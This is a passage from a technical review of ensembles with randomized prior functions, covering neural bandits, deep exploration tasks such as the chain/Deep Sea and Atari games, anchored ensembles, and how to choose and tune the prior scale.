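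With 200 actions, ensembles with prior functions did about as well as the linear hypermodel. With more actions, they fell well behind, and even 300 members did not close the gap. The researchers suspect that the individual networks do not learn to predict rewards reliably enough.

### A larger neural bandit

"Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks" compares six methods, including ensembles with and without additive priors, on a neural bandit that Osband and colleagues had built from the Neural Testbed. The bandit has 1,000 actions, each described by 100 numbers. As in the testbed, the probabilities come from a random network, which here sets each action's chance of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 30 seeds.

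The researchers tuned weight decay separately for each method on the bandit. They kept the other settings, including ensemble size and prior scale, from earlier tuning on the testbed's classification problems. After each round, every method took one training step on 128 examples from its 10,000 most recent observations.

The epinet had the lowest regret throughout and used a small fraction of the computation of a large ensemble. The paper plots the regret of the two ensembles but does not give the numbers. Its numerical evidence is a correlation. Across all six methods, the quality of joint predictions on the testbed had a correlation of 0.73 (uncertainty range 0.65 to 0.81) with performance on the bandit. For marginal predictions, the correlation was −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21).

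This correlation is indirect evidence that random priors help. The hypermodel, the ensemble with additive priors and the epinet all contain random priors, and they made better joint predictions on the testbed than the other three methods. The correlation suggests that they also had lower regret as a group, but it doesn't show how much adding a prior to an ensemble would change its regret if everything else stayed the same.

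The problem again favours priors that resemble the network that generates the rewards. The epinet's prior networks, for example, came from the same distribution as the reward network. This may also partly explain the high correlation, since the testbed and the bandit use the same kind of random network.

### How many members does a bandit need?

A random prior helps only if at least one member predicts a high reward for a good untried action. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of rating the best action highest. The chance that none of them does is 35% with ten members and about 0.003% with 100. If no member favours the action, the algorithm may never try it, because each member keeps the same prior function throughout. The infinite ensembles in the linear test avoided this problem by drawing a new prior in every round.

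*Ensemble Sampling* (2017) measured the effect of ensemble size on a bandit with 50 unrelated actions, where exact Thompson sampling is possible. Larger ensembles had regret closer to that of the exact method. In *Hypermodels for Exploration*, on a similar problem with many unrelated actions, an ensemble with priors needed 50 to 100 times as much computation as a linear hypermodel to reach the same low regret.

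Fewer members may be enough when actions share features, since trying one action then gives information about others. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) proves that for d features and T rounds, an ensemble with on the order of d log T members has regret of at most the order of (d log T)^(5/2) √T. With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, d log T is about 184, although the theorem leaves out constant factors. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on total regret doubles when the number of rounds quadruples, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. An earlier guarantee required the number of members to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which would be impractical for neural networks.

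The new proof covers only linear rewards. For neural bandits, researchers have looked for designs that need less computation. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) reports that its method had the lowest regret and used the least computation of those it compared on a neural bandit. The other methods also used approximate posteriors, so this result reflects the efficiency of the whole design rather than the effect of adding a random prior.

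## Exploration tasks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect both its immediate reward and the situations it meets later. A robot that turns left at a junction gets no reward for turning, but the turn determines which corridor it enters. Many agents learn a value for each action in each situation, or state. The value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards.

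In a bandit problem, the agent sees the result of a choice immediately, but in an exploration task it may have to take hundreds of steps that earn nothing, or are even penalized, before it finds out whether they lead to a reward. A plain deep ensemble can do badly on these tasks because there may be nothing to make its members' predictions differ until the first reward arrives.

### When every reward so far is zero

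Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The training target for the value of that action is r plus γ times the highest value the network currently predicts for any action in s′, where γ is a discount factor of at most one. If every reward so far has been zero, a network that predicts zero everywhere meets all these targets exactly. Bootstrapping only resamples those zero rewards, so all the ensemble members can learn to predict zero even for states the agent has never reached.

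*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes each member's additive prior p in the targets as well as the predictions. With f as the trained network, each member minimises

Σ (r + γ maxₐ′ [f_θ⁻(s′, a′) + p(s′, a′)] − [f_θ(s, a) + p(s, a)])²

where θ⁻ is an earlier copy of the trainable weights θ.

Suppose the agent has moved from A to B without reward and has not yet tried either of the two actions at B. One ensemble member estimates their values as 0.4 and −0.2, and another as −0.3 and −0.1. With γ = 1, the first member's target for moving from A to B is 0.4, and the second member's is −0.1. When the agent follows the first member, it will therefore go back to B to try the action valued at 0.4. When it follows the second, it will avoid B if another route is worth zero. In this way, disagreement about an untried action spreads backwards to the steps that lead to it.

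The maximum in the formula also makes the members' estimates optimistic on average. If a member's estimates for two untried actions are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one will be positive in 75% of members. If those estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the higher one is 0.56 on average.

### Following one member for a whole episode

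The agent is a modified version of bootstrapped DQN (deep Q-network), an earlier agent that trains an ensemble of value networks. Each new experience has a 50% chance of entering each member's training data. The agent uses Thompson sampling, but it draws a new member only at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task) and follows that member throughout.

Keeping the same ensemble member matters when a reward is many steps away. Suppose half the members favour going right at all 20 steps of a corridor, and the other half favour going left. An agent that follows one member throughout has a 50% chance of reaching the right-hand end, while an agent that draws a new member at each step has a chance of about one in a million. Researchers call coordinated search over many steps deep exploration.

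### The chain task

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tested the agent on a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it falls one row and moves left or right. Each move right subtracts 0.01/N from its score, while moving left has no effect on the score. The only positive reward is 1, for moving right in the rightmost column at the end of the episode. An agent that goes right at every step scores 0.99, and any other route scores zero or less.

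The agent has two actions, and a random pattern, fixed for the whole run, determines which one moves it right in each square. The agent therefore can't succeed by repeating one action. An agent that acts at random finds the reward about once in 2ᴺ episodes, or once in a million for N = 20.

The researchers compared three agents, each with 20 members:

- Bootstrapping alone.
- Bootstrapping with each member's starting weights as its anchors.
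- Bootstrapping with an additive prior.

The experiments covered problem sizes N from 5 to 60, with five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. A problem counted as learned once the average regret per episode fell below 0.9. All three agents did much better than a single network that explored through occasional random actions, but only the one with additive priors could solve large problems. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, so doubling N made learning take about eight times as long, whereas doubling N from 20 to 40 multiplies the expected time for random search by about a million.

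In further tests, larger ensembles solved larger problems, although the benefit levelled off fairly early. Dropout and NoisyNet, two methods that add randomness inside a single network, failed to scale even after tuning. An agent that received a bonus for visiting rarely seen squares also did much worse than one with additive priors, even though it had exact visit counts.

### Was the contest with anchors fair?

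The chain task is the most direct comparison of additive priors and anchors, and additive priors clearly performed better. The two methods are equivalent in linear models, so the difference must come from how neural networks train or how the researchers set up each method.

The additive prior and the anchors used random functions of different sizes. The researchers tuned the scale of the additive prior and settled on multiplying the random network's output by 10. For anchors, they tuned the strength of the pull but used ordinary starting weights as the anchors. With one hidden layer of 20 units and standard starting weights, a network's initial outputs on a 20-by-20 grid have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Multiplying the outputs by 10 raises this to about 0.7, much closer to the reward of 1. Anchors with larger weights might have done better.

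The task's grid encoding may also have made anchors redundant. The network's input is a list of zeros with a single 1 for the agent's current square. Without weight decay, the weights for an unvisited square keep their starting values whether or not a penalty pulls them there, as do the weights for blank pixels in MNIST. This could explain why strengthening the penalty brought little or no benefit.

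The experiment also didn't include a seed ensemble, because all three agents used bootstrapping. Bootstrapping should make little difference as long as all the data support the same conclusion. It matters more when the agent first finds the reward, because each member has a 50% chance of never training on that experience. A seed ensemble would train every member on it, so it might learn faster from a lucky discovery.

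### Cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

The chain has few separate squares, so an agent could solve it with a table of values instead of a neural network. The second test, cartpole swing-up, has continuous positions and speeds. A pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to swing it up by moving the cart back and forth. The agent receives a reward only while the pole is within about 18 degrees of vertical, near the centre and nearly still. Moving the cart carries a penalty of 0.1, so an agent that has never received a reward does best by standing still.

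Only the agent with additive priors earned any positive reward. Bootstrapping alone failed, as did an ordinary DQN and D4PG, which was a leading algorithm for continuous control at the time. The published comparison did not include anchors.

The third test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. The agent sees only pixels. All the ensemble members shared one image-processing network to save computation. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer reported that additive priors greatly improved exploration, but they ran only three seeds and published the scores only as a chart. Scores in this game can jump when an agent happens to find a new room, so three seeds are not much evidence.

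### Anchored ensembles in control tasks

Two other studies compared anchors with seed ensembles on control tasks, and neither found a benefit from anchors. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2018) used an easier cartpole task, in which the pole starts upright and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. At each step, the agent fitted a normal distribution to the ensemble members' values for each action, then chose each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one.

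Over 1,000 episodes, an anchored ensemble of ten networks earned about as much as a single network that explored with random actions, though it learned more steadily. The anchored ensemble did no better than an ordinary one. The agent earns a reward at almost every step, so this task can't show whether anchors help when rewards are sparse. Pearce and colleagues found that disagreement among the anchored networks stayed high, as it should, in a state the agent had probably never visited, but they did not report the same check for the ordinary ensemble.

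Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021), in *Which Model to Trust*, used ensembles to predict how the environment would respond to an action. At each step, their agent simulated 500 random sequences of actions and took the first action of the best sequence. Sometimes it explored instead, by taking the action the ensemble was most uncertain about. The table shows the average return on three of the six tasks, with standard errors over five seeds. Returns closer to zero are better.

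| Task | Single network | Seed ensemble | Anchored ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −425 ± 26 | −353 ± 22 | −408 ± 27 |
| Inverted pendulum | −280 ± 39 | −81 ± 19 | −290 ± 40 |
| Inverted double pendulum | −66 ± 2 | −48 ± 2 | −59 ± 2 |

The seed ensemble did better than the anchored one on all three tasks, and the gap was clear on the two inverted pendulums, where both ensembles used networks of the same size. Across all six tasks, Arcieri and colleagues found that anchored ensembles did not generally beat even a single network. These tasks give feedback at every step, and the planner was given the reward function, so the returns depended mainly on accurate predictions. Pulling the networks too strongly towards random weights could have made those predictions worse.

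All of these studies used the starting weights as anchors instead of drawing the anchors separately, so they may not have tested the most effective form of anchoring.

### Ensembles that predict the environment

An ensemble that predicts the next state is less likely to collapse than one that predicts value. Even if every reward is zero, the agent still observes which state follows each action, so the members do not train only on zeros.

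Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested deep ensembles without random priors. In one task, the agent started near one end of a line of 50 states, with a reward of 0.001 at that end and 1 at the far end. The agent planned ahead with its learned model and received a bonus for reaching states where the ensemble members disagreed. It did almost as well as agents that used Gaussian processes, which calculate uncertainty much more exactly. An ensemble without random priors can therefore be enough for exploration over many steps if its members predict something that varies. However, the line is much easier than the chain task because a wrong step doesn't end the agent's chance of success.

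In *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty*, Ovalle and Lucas (2020) added random priors to a network that predicted the next screen and reward in Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man in which a ghost chases the player partly at random. The network had ten output branches, each trained on a different random selection of the data.

When the researchers averaged the branches, priors raised the accuracy in predicting the ghost's position from 36% to 48%. The share of predicted screens with the right number of ghosts rose from 63% to 86%. Accuracy over the whole screen did not change, because most squares are easy to predict. Agents that planned with these models also scored more consistently when the models had priors, although the researchers tested each setting on only ten games.

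These are gains in the accuracy of the combined prediction and don't show that disagreement between the branches improved. Ovalle and Lucas suggest that the prior keeps the branches diverse and prevents early overconfidence, but they did not measure whether the branches disagreed more in unfamiliar situations.

### Later results on the chain task

The chain task became a standard test under the name Deep Sea. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) included it in bsuite, a collection of small experiments that each test one ability. Of the three agents that paper compared on Deep Sea, only bootstrapped DQN handled large grids. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which also used bsuite, lists its bootstrapped DQN as having prior networks. If the 2019 agent had them too, its success reflects the whole design, not just the prior.

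The suite's exploration score is the share of 62 sparse-reward tasks on which the agent consistently obtains the reward. The tasks are made up of Deep Sea, a random version of Deep Sea, and cartpole swing-up. Methods other than random priors can also do well on them. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) solved a 30-by-30 Deep Sea with a different way of estimating uncertainty.

*Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of the prior on grids of size 10 to 50. With a suitable prior, bootstrapped DQN solved the standard version at every size. Without priors, it performed worse, even with a large bonus for disagreement. This supports the 2018 result, although the researchers were also at DeepMind and used the same family of agents.

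Additive priors did much worse on the random version, in which each step has a 1/N chance of going wrong, so even perfect play succeeds in only about 36% of episodes. Flennerhag and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by training separate networks to explore. These networks received a bonus for steps where the ensemble members' prediction errors (the gap between the target and the predicted value) differed.

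The paper attributes the failure to biased uncertainty about value. The value of an action depends on every state that might follow, so an ensemble has to generalise correctly to futures it hasn't seen, whereas the paper's bonus concerns only a step the agent has taken. The experiment shows that the bonus helps, but it is less clear that bias is the reason, because a noisy task also makes it harder for any ensemble member to learn from a rare success.

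The most recent rerun is in Vashishtha (2026), *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*. On a grid of size 20, an ensemble of 20 members with additive priors learned the task in an average of 5,210 episodes over ten seeds. This agrees reasonably well with the N³ rule, which gives 8,000 if we ignore the unknown constant. An ordinary DQN never found the reward in 10,000 episodes. The comparison included no bootstrapped ensemble without priors, so it confirms that the 2018 agent works but doesn't retest what the prior adds.

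Copying error also relies on fixed random functions and may take less computation, but *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it is likely to shrink too quickly for deep exploration. A network can learn to copy the random function at a familiar junction even if the corridors beyond it are unexplored, so the error at the junction is a poor guide to them. The paper therefore uses an ensemble of value functions. Adding the copying error to the reward, as Burda and colleagues did, can spread its effect to earlier steps, but only after the agent has visited the unfamiliar state at least once.

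### Atari games with more seeds

Flennerhag and colleagues also tested priors on difficult Atari games, with eight seeds and 20 billion steps per run. They started from R2D2, a strong agent with a memory of earlier screens, and added their disagreement bonus with and without additive priors. The table gives scores on six of the games.

| Game | R2D2 | With bonus, no priors | With bonus and priors |
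|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 15,680 | 13,000 | 10,916 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,061 | 5,233 | 2,833 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 5,323 | 40,544 | 61,168 |
| Solaris | 3,787 | 14,712 | 15,230 |
| Venture | 1,971 | 2,000 | 1,977 |

Priors had no significant benefit overall. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score was almost twice as high without priors as with them, while on Private Eye it was higher with priors. These results weaken the evidence for priors from the 2018 experiment on Montezuma's Revenge but do not directly contradict it. The newer agents already had a separate incentive to explore, so priors may have had less to add. The two experiments also used very different base agents and amounts of training.

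By contrast, the same researchers found priors essential in Deep Sea. There, the network can treat each square separately, so a random function easily gives an unvisited square its own value. On a game screen, most pixels stay the same from one step to the next, so a random network may give a new situation almost the same value as a familiar one. Training would then remove most of the difference between ensemble members. No one appears to have tested this explanation by measuring disagreement between members on new screens.

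### Is reward good evidence about disagreement?

As in bandits, an ensemble can explore well even if its uncertainty is badly calibrated. On the chain task, the total penalty for going right all the way is only 0.01, while an agent that misses the reward forgoes 0.99. If the ensemble's members disagree too much, the agent may greatly overestimate what it might find, but it loses little except time. If they disagree too little, it may underestimate what it might find and never reach the reward.

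Vashishtha's own method trains one network on real experience mixed with 50 invented steps, redrawn before each episode. These steps connect random squares and carry random rewards between 0 and 1. Their average reward is 0.5, although a real step almost never earns anything. Vashishtha deliberately chose this far too optimistic range to encourage exploration, not to describe the task. The agent still learned the task in 602 episodes, nearly nine times faster than the ensemble with additive priors. Without the invented steps, it failed on all ten seeds.

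The agent with exact visit counts was also optimistic about rarely seen squares but did much worse than the ensemble with priors, so optimism alone doesn't explain every result. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer suggest that count-based bonuses spread uncertainty inefficiently over many steps. Following one ensemble member for a whole episode lets the agent act on a single consistent guess, which seems to help even if the guess is wrong.

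Caron and colleagues provide better evidence that disagreement between ensemble members is itself useful. They used a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and changed only the agent's exploration bonus. When noise varied between states, the agent succeeded within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with a bonus based on disagreement, and in eight with a bonus based on total uncertainty, which includes noise. With constant noise, the figures were 17 and 10. None of these ensembles had random priors, so the experiment supports using disagreement but doesn't show that priors improve it.

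Vashishtha also measured disagreement directly, on a regression problem whose 300 training points form a ring around an empty centre. The table gives the average disagreement between ten networks, measured as the information their predictions would provide about which network is right.

| Ensemble | Empty centre | Near the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| Bootstrapping with additive priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 3.8 |

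Additive priors and bootstrapping together nearly doubled the disagreement between ensemble members in the centre and more than doubled it near the data. The larger spread may help an agent explore, because the agent tries something new only if a member predicts a high enough value for it. Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the contrast in disagreement between the two regions, which was greater for the seed ensemble.

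## How much the results depend on the prior scale

The prior scale, β, multiplies the output of each member's fixed random network. It sets how far apart the members' predictions are before training, and therefore how far apart they can stay where there are no data. The right value depends on the task. Random functions with values of around 1 would be far too large for a task whose outcomes vary by 0.01, but would make no visible difference to a model of house prices in dollars.

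When the prior scale β is zero, an ensemble with additive priors is an ordinary ensemble, whose members may agree closely on unfamiliar inputs. A very small β changes little, because the members' different starting weights still cause more disagreement than the priors add.

A very large β also causes errors near the data. In an earlier example, the target was 5 and one member's fixed network produced 3, so its trained network had to learn 2. With a prior ten times as large, the fixed network produces 30 and the trained network has to learn −25. If the trained network's output is off by 1%, the prediction is off by 0.02 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. More data and longer training reduce this error, but a larger prior needs more of both.

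A large prior scale can also make the averaged prediction worse. Where no data constrain the members, the average of M random functions with standard deviation β still has a standard deviation of β/√M. With ten members, this standard deviation is 0.3 for β = 1 and 3.2 for β = 10.

In reinforcement learning, the prior enters both the prediction and the training target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that this amounts to training an ordinary value network on an altered reward. With the scale written out, the altered reward is

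r + γβp(s′, a′) − βp(s, a)

Suppose γ is 1, the real reward is 1, and the unscaled prior is 0.2 at the current step and 0.5 at the next. The altered reward is then 1.3 with β = 1 and 4 with β = 10. These additions largely cancel over an episode, but they add noise to individual training steps, and the noise grows with β. Diaz-Bone and colleagues reduced the problem by using separate networks to learn the reward and to cancel the prior. In a cartpole test with a fixed policy, this improved the detection of rarely visited states and made disagreement match error more closely.

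### Results of the sweeps

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* varied the prior scale β on the chain task and recorded the largest grid the agent solved within 50,000 episodes. The agent solved the largest grid with β = 10. On cartpole swing-up, agents with a small β soon settled on standing still and earned no reward. Agents with a large β learned more slowly because they needed more experience to cancel the prior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer expected these agents to learn the task eventually, but did not show it.

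They also varied β on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent's behavior changed greatly. Three seeds per setting are too few to identify the best value.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that results on the Neural Testbed were less sensitive to the prior scale, β. On problems with 100 input values and little noise, the joint score depended on β, but not strongly once β was roughly right. With β at zero and few training examples, the ensemble did little better than guessing 50/50. The team reports a similar trend in other settings.

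What counts as "roughly right" depended on the noise. The testbed divides the generating network's class scores by a number called the temperature, so a low temperature makes the labels nearly certain. Dwaracherla and colleagues tied the values of β that they tried to the temperature:

| Temperature | Noise in the labels | Smallest β tried | Largest β tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Low | 3 | 300 |
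| 0.1 | Medium | 0.9 | 30 |
| 0.5 | High | 0.4 | 6 |

A β of 30 is in the middle of the first range and far outside the last one. On real data, an engineer would not know the temperature, so they would have to search a much wider range.

The softmax function may explain part of the tolerance. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the difference between a member's class scores comes only from its prior and has standard deviation β. The share of members that give either class a probability above 95% is then practically zero for β = 0.3, 33% for β = 3, 92% for β = 30 and 99% for β = 300. Beyond β = 30, nearly all members are already above that threshold, so a larger prior changes few predictions. Regression outputs have no such limit, so a prior ten times as large can make the spread ten times as wide.

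On CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues used several different scales:

| Experiment | Prior scale |
|---|---|
| 100 members, clean labels | 30 |
| 10 members, clean labels | Best of 1, 3, 10 and 30 for each training set size |
| Various ensemble sizes, 1% random labels | 3 |
| 10 members, 25% of labels wrong in five classes | Best of 0, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 |

One experiment used a prior scale of 30 and another used 3, without explanation. Ensemble size is one possible reason, since a small ensemble averages out less of a large prior. Label noise is another, because class scores should be less extreme when labels are noisy. The largest scale in the ten-member sweep was 30, so these experiments don't show whether a larger prior would have done even better.

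### The best scale without bootstrapping

For linear regression, Dwaracherla and colleagues derive the best prior scale for an ensemble with priors but no bootstrapping. Let s₀² be the true prior variance of each weight, s² the noise variance and T the number of data points. They assume the noise variance is the same everywhere and the inputs are equally informative about every weight. For large T, the data then amount to about T noisy readings of each weight.

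1. Adding the precisions of the prior and the data gives the correct posterior variance, s₀²s² / (s² + Ts₀²).
2. Without bootstrapping, members differ only in their random draws from the prior. Training shrinks each draw by the factor s² / (s² + Ts₀²). If the draws have variance b², the members' predictions of the weight have variance b²s⁴ / (s² + Ts₀²)².
3. Setting the two variances equal and solving for b² gives the best variance for the draws:

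b² = (1 + Ts₀²/s²) s₀²

If both true variances are 1 and T = 99, then b² is 100, so the draws need a standard deviation of 10, even though the true prior has a standard deviation of 1. Training shrinks each draw to one hundredth of its size, which gives the correct posterior standard deviation of 0.1.

This scale is right only if the data cover every direction equally. Suppose the two-weight model has 99 observations along its first direction and still none along its second. The table shows the standard deviation across members for different prior scales.

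| Standard deviation of the prior draws | Seen direction, original targets | Seen direction, noisy targets | Unseen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Exact posterior | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

With the original targets, no single prior scale gives the right uncertainty along both directions. Every scale makes the spread along the unseen direction 100 times the spread along the seen one, when it should be 10 times. A scale of 10 is correct along the seen direction but overstates the uncertainty tenfold along the unseen one, while a scale of 1 is correct along the unseen direction but understates the uncertainty tenfold along the seen one.

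Adding noise to the targets solves this problem. The spread along the seen direction then comes mostly from the noise and barely changes as the prior scale goes from 0.1 to 3. The designer can therefore choose the scale that suits the unseen direction.

### Scores that depend on the scale

In the same model with the original targets, changing the prior scale multiplies every member's deviation from the average by the same factor, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. A badly chosen scale could therefore go unnoticed in a detection test.

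Ciosek and colleagues varied the scale of their networks' starting weights from 0.01 to 10 and found that detection based on copying error was stable within about one order of magnitude. If training were exact and the scale multiplied both networks' outputs by the same number, it would not affect the ranking of inputs by copying error. The changes outside the stable range may therefore occur because the networks are harder to train at extreme scales.

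The negative log-likelihood depends on how much the ensemble members disagree. Suppose outcomes in a region without data vary with a standard deviation of 1 around the ensemble's average prediction. Compared with predicting the correct standard deviation, predicting 10 raises the negative log-likelihood by 1.8 per outcome, while predicting 0.1 raises it by 47. On unfamiliar inputs, a prior that is too large is therefore much safer than one that is too small. This also holds in exploration tasks like the chain.

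### Were the comparisons fair?

Tuning the prior scale β gives the ensemble with priors an advantage unrelated to the quality of its uncertainty estimates, because it has more settings to choose from. On the Neural Testbed, Dwaracherla and colleagues tried five strengths of weight decay for the seed ensemble, and up to 30 settings for the ensemble with priors, combining the same five strengths with up to six prior scales. In one of their two comparisons, they chose the setting with the best average over ten random seeds for each problem and reported that setting's score.

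The best of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. If all the settings were equally good and their measured scores were independent, the best of 30 would score about 0.9 standard errors better than the best of five on average. Averaging over many problems would not remove this advantage, because the researchers picked the best-scoring setting separately for each problem. They could have removed it by choosing the setting on one group of random problems and scoring it on another.

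Other results are harder to attribute to tuning. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with 100 members, the prior scale was 30 for all four training set sizes, and the ensemble with priors still made much better joint predictions than the seed ensemble. The comparison also favoured the seed ensemble in one respect, because Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the weight decay by testing seed ensembles of ten networks and then used the same value for the ensembles with priors.

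In the 2021 version of the testbed, Osband and colleagues set β to 3 divided by the square root of the temperature, so this version involved no search over β either. The ensemble with priors still made much better joint predictions than the seed ensemble. However, because the formula uses the temperature, both the scale and the prior functions were matched to the process that generated the data.

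On the chain task, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tuned every method by grid search, including the anchors, dropout and the bonus for rarely visited squares. Plain bootstrapping had no prior scale to tune. But lucky tuning could hardly explain why only the agent with additive priors solved large grids, since the other methods failed to scale at all.

Tuning matters more in the CIFAR-10 test with wrong labels in five classes. Priors barely helped even at the best scale. The scales tried included zero, so priors may not have helped at any of them. But the largest was 10, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit at 30, the scale used with clean labels.

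### Familiar data can favour the wrong scale

People usually set a number such as β by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on a random sample of held-out data. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) shows how this can fail. The task was to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using 48 features such as temperature and days on a ventilator. The patients were divided into 50 clusters. Training used 250 patients from the largest cluster, and testing used 250 others from that cluster and 250 from a different one.

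The ensemble had 100 members with additive priors and bootstrapping, and was tested at prior scales (β) of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Reducing the scale improved the joint score on the familiar cluster but worsened it on the unfamiliar one. An engineer who tuned β on familiar patients would therefore have chosen a scale too small for unfamiliar ones, even when using a joint score instead of a marginal one.

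The two-weight table suggests why. With noisy targets, a prior that is far too small gives almost the correct spread along the seen direction, so familiar data provide hardly any evidence against it. A large prior leaves errors that the trained networks fail to cancel, and these show up on familiar data. Without bootstrapping, the linear theory predicts the opposite mistake, that a prior chosen using familiar data will be too wide. The hospital experiment can't test that prediction, because its ensembles with priors all used bootstrapping.

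Other training choices showed similar conflicts:

- Stronger weight decay worsened the score on familiar patients. On unfamiliar patients, it first helped and then hurt.
- Longer training improved the score on familiar patients, but on unfamiliar ones the score eventually got worse.

A value of β chosen for one training length or strength of weight decay may therefore be wrong for another.

The best settings can also change as new data arrive. In a further test, the ensembles received labelled data from some patients in the second cluster. The weight decay strength that had previously worked best for that cluster now brought the smallest improvement, and the prior scale involved a similar trade-off. Some models got worse with the extra data. The paper concludes that there is no consistent procedure for reliably retuning the settings after each new batch.

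### Choosing the scale without unfamiliar data

One way to choose a prior is to look at what it predicts before any training. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building statistical models, recommends this and calls it a prior predictive check. The modeller draws random functions from the prior, simulates outcomes and judges whether they are plausible. This avoids using the same data both to choose the prior and to fit the model. Experts also often find it easier to judge measurable outcomes than abstract parameters.

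Suppose an engineer is predicting a town's electricity demand. They can draw a thousand random prior functions at each candidate scale and look at their values for a day hotter than any on record. The scale is too small if those values vary by only 0.1 megawatts, because demand on such a day is more uncertain than that, and too large if they vary by 1,000 megawatts, because the town's demand can't exceed 50.

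A check like this could have suggested a good scale for the chain task, where a β of 10 brings the random network's outputs close to the size of the reward. The grid search found the same value by running the agent on the task many times.

The check can't show how much of the prior will remain after training. Prior functions that vary widely at an unfamiliar input don't help if the trained networks cancel them there, as in the earlier example of straight lines. The engineer also needs some idea of what unfamiliar inputs will look like, though not of their outcomes.

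An engineer can test prior scales by removing one cluster of data, training an ensemble at each scale, scoring the joint predictions on that cluster, and repeating this with other clusters. The hospital experiment held out clusters in this way to evaluate models, and the same split could be used to tune the scale. It would match the real problem of predicting on unfamiliar inputs more closely than a random split would. But the best scale for a nearby cluster may be too small for inputs much further away, and each combination of cluster and scale requires training another ensemble.

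The prior's shape may need tuning too. For their exploration method, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2026) tried length scales of 1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 in each of five environments and kept the one that gave the best exploration, which was 1 in three environments and 7.5 in two. Since these values are the ends of the range, the best ones may lie outside it. Tuning in a new environment also uses up much of the experience that better exploration is supposed to save.

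Diaz-Bone and colleagues also avoided tuning the size of the exploration bonus, using the same weight for it in all five environments. To make this possible, they limited the prior's output to a fixed range and divided the estimated task rewards by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles whenever that gap was above 1.

When tuning β is impractical, bootstrapping offers some protection against a bad choice, as it did on the testbed, where one setting had to be used for every problem. In the two-weight table, noisy targets keep the spread about right along the seen direction even if β is wrong, but the spread along the unseen direction is still proportional to β.

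Theory can also set the prior's size and shape. For copying error, Zanger and colleagues (2026) used random functions matched to the network, which leave no β to tune. These functions are not matched to the task, however, so the size of the targets still matters, as He and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

These methods may leave several plausible scales. One option is then to repeat the analysis with each of them, as *STAMP* (2026) did in modeling where basketball teams take their shots. It simulated 800 data sets for each candidate pair of prior scales, used two summary statistics to check whether the simulations were realistic, and repeated its analysis with all seven pairs that passed. Doing the same with a deep ensemble would mean training a new ensemble for each scale. It would show whether a practical decision, such as which patients to refer to a doctor, depends on a value of β that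 the data cannot determine.
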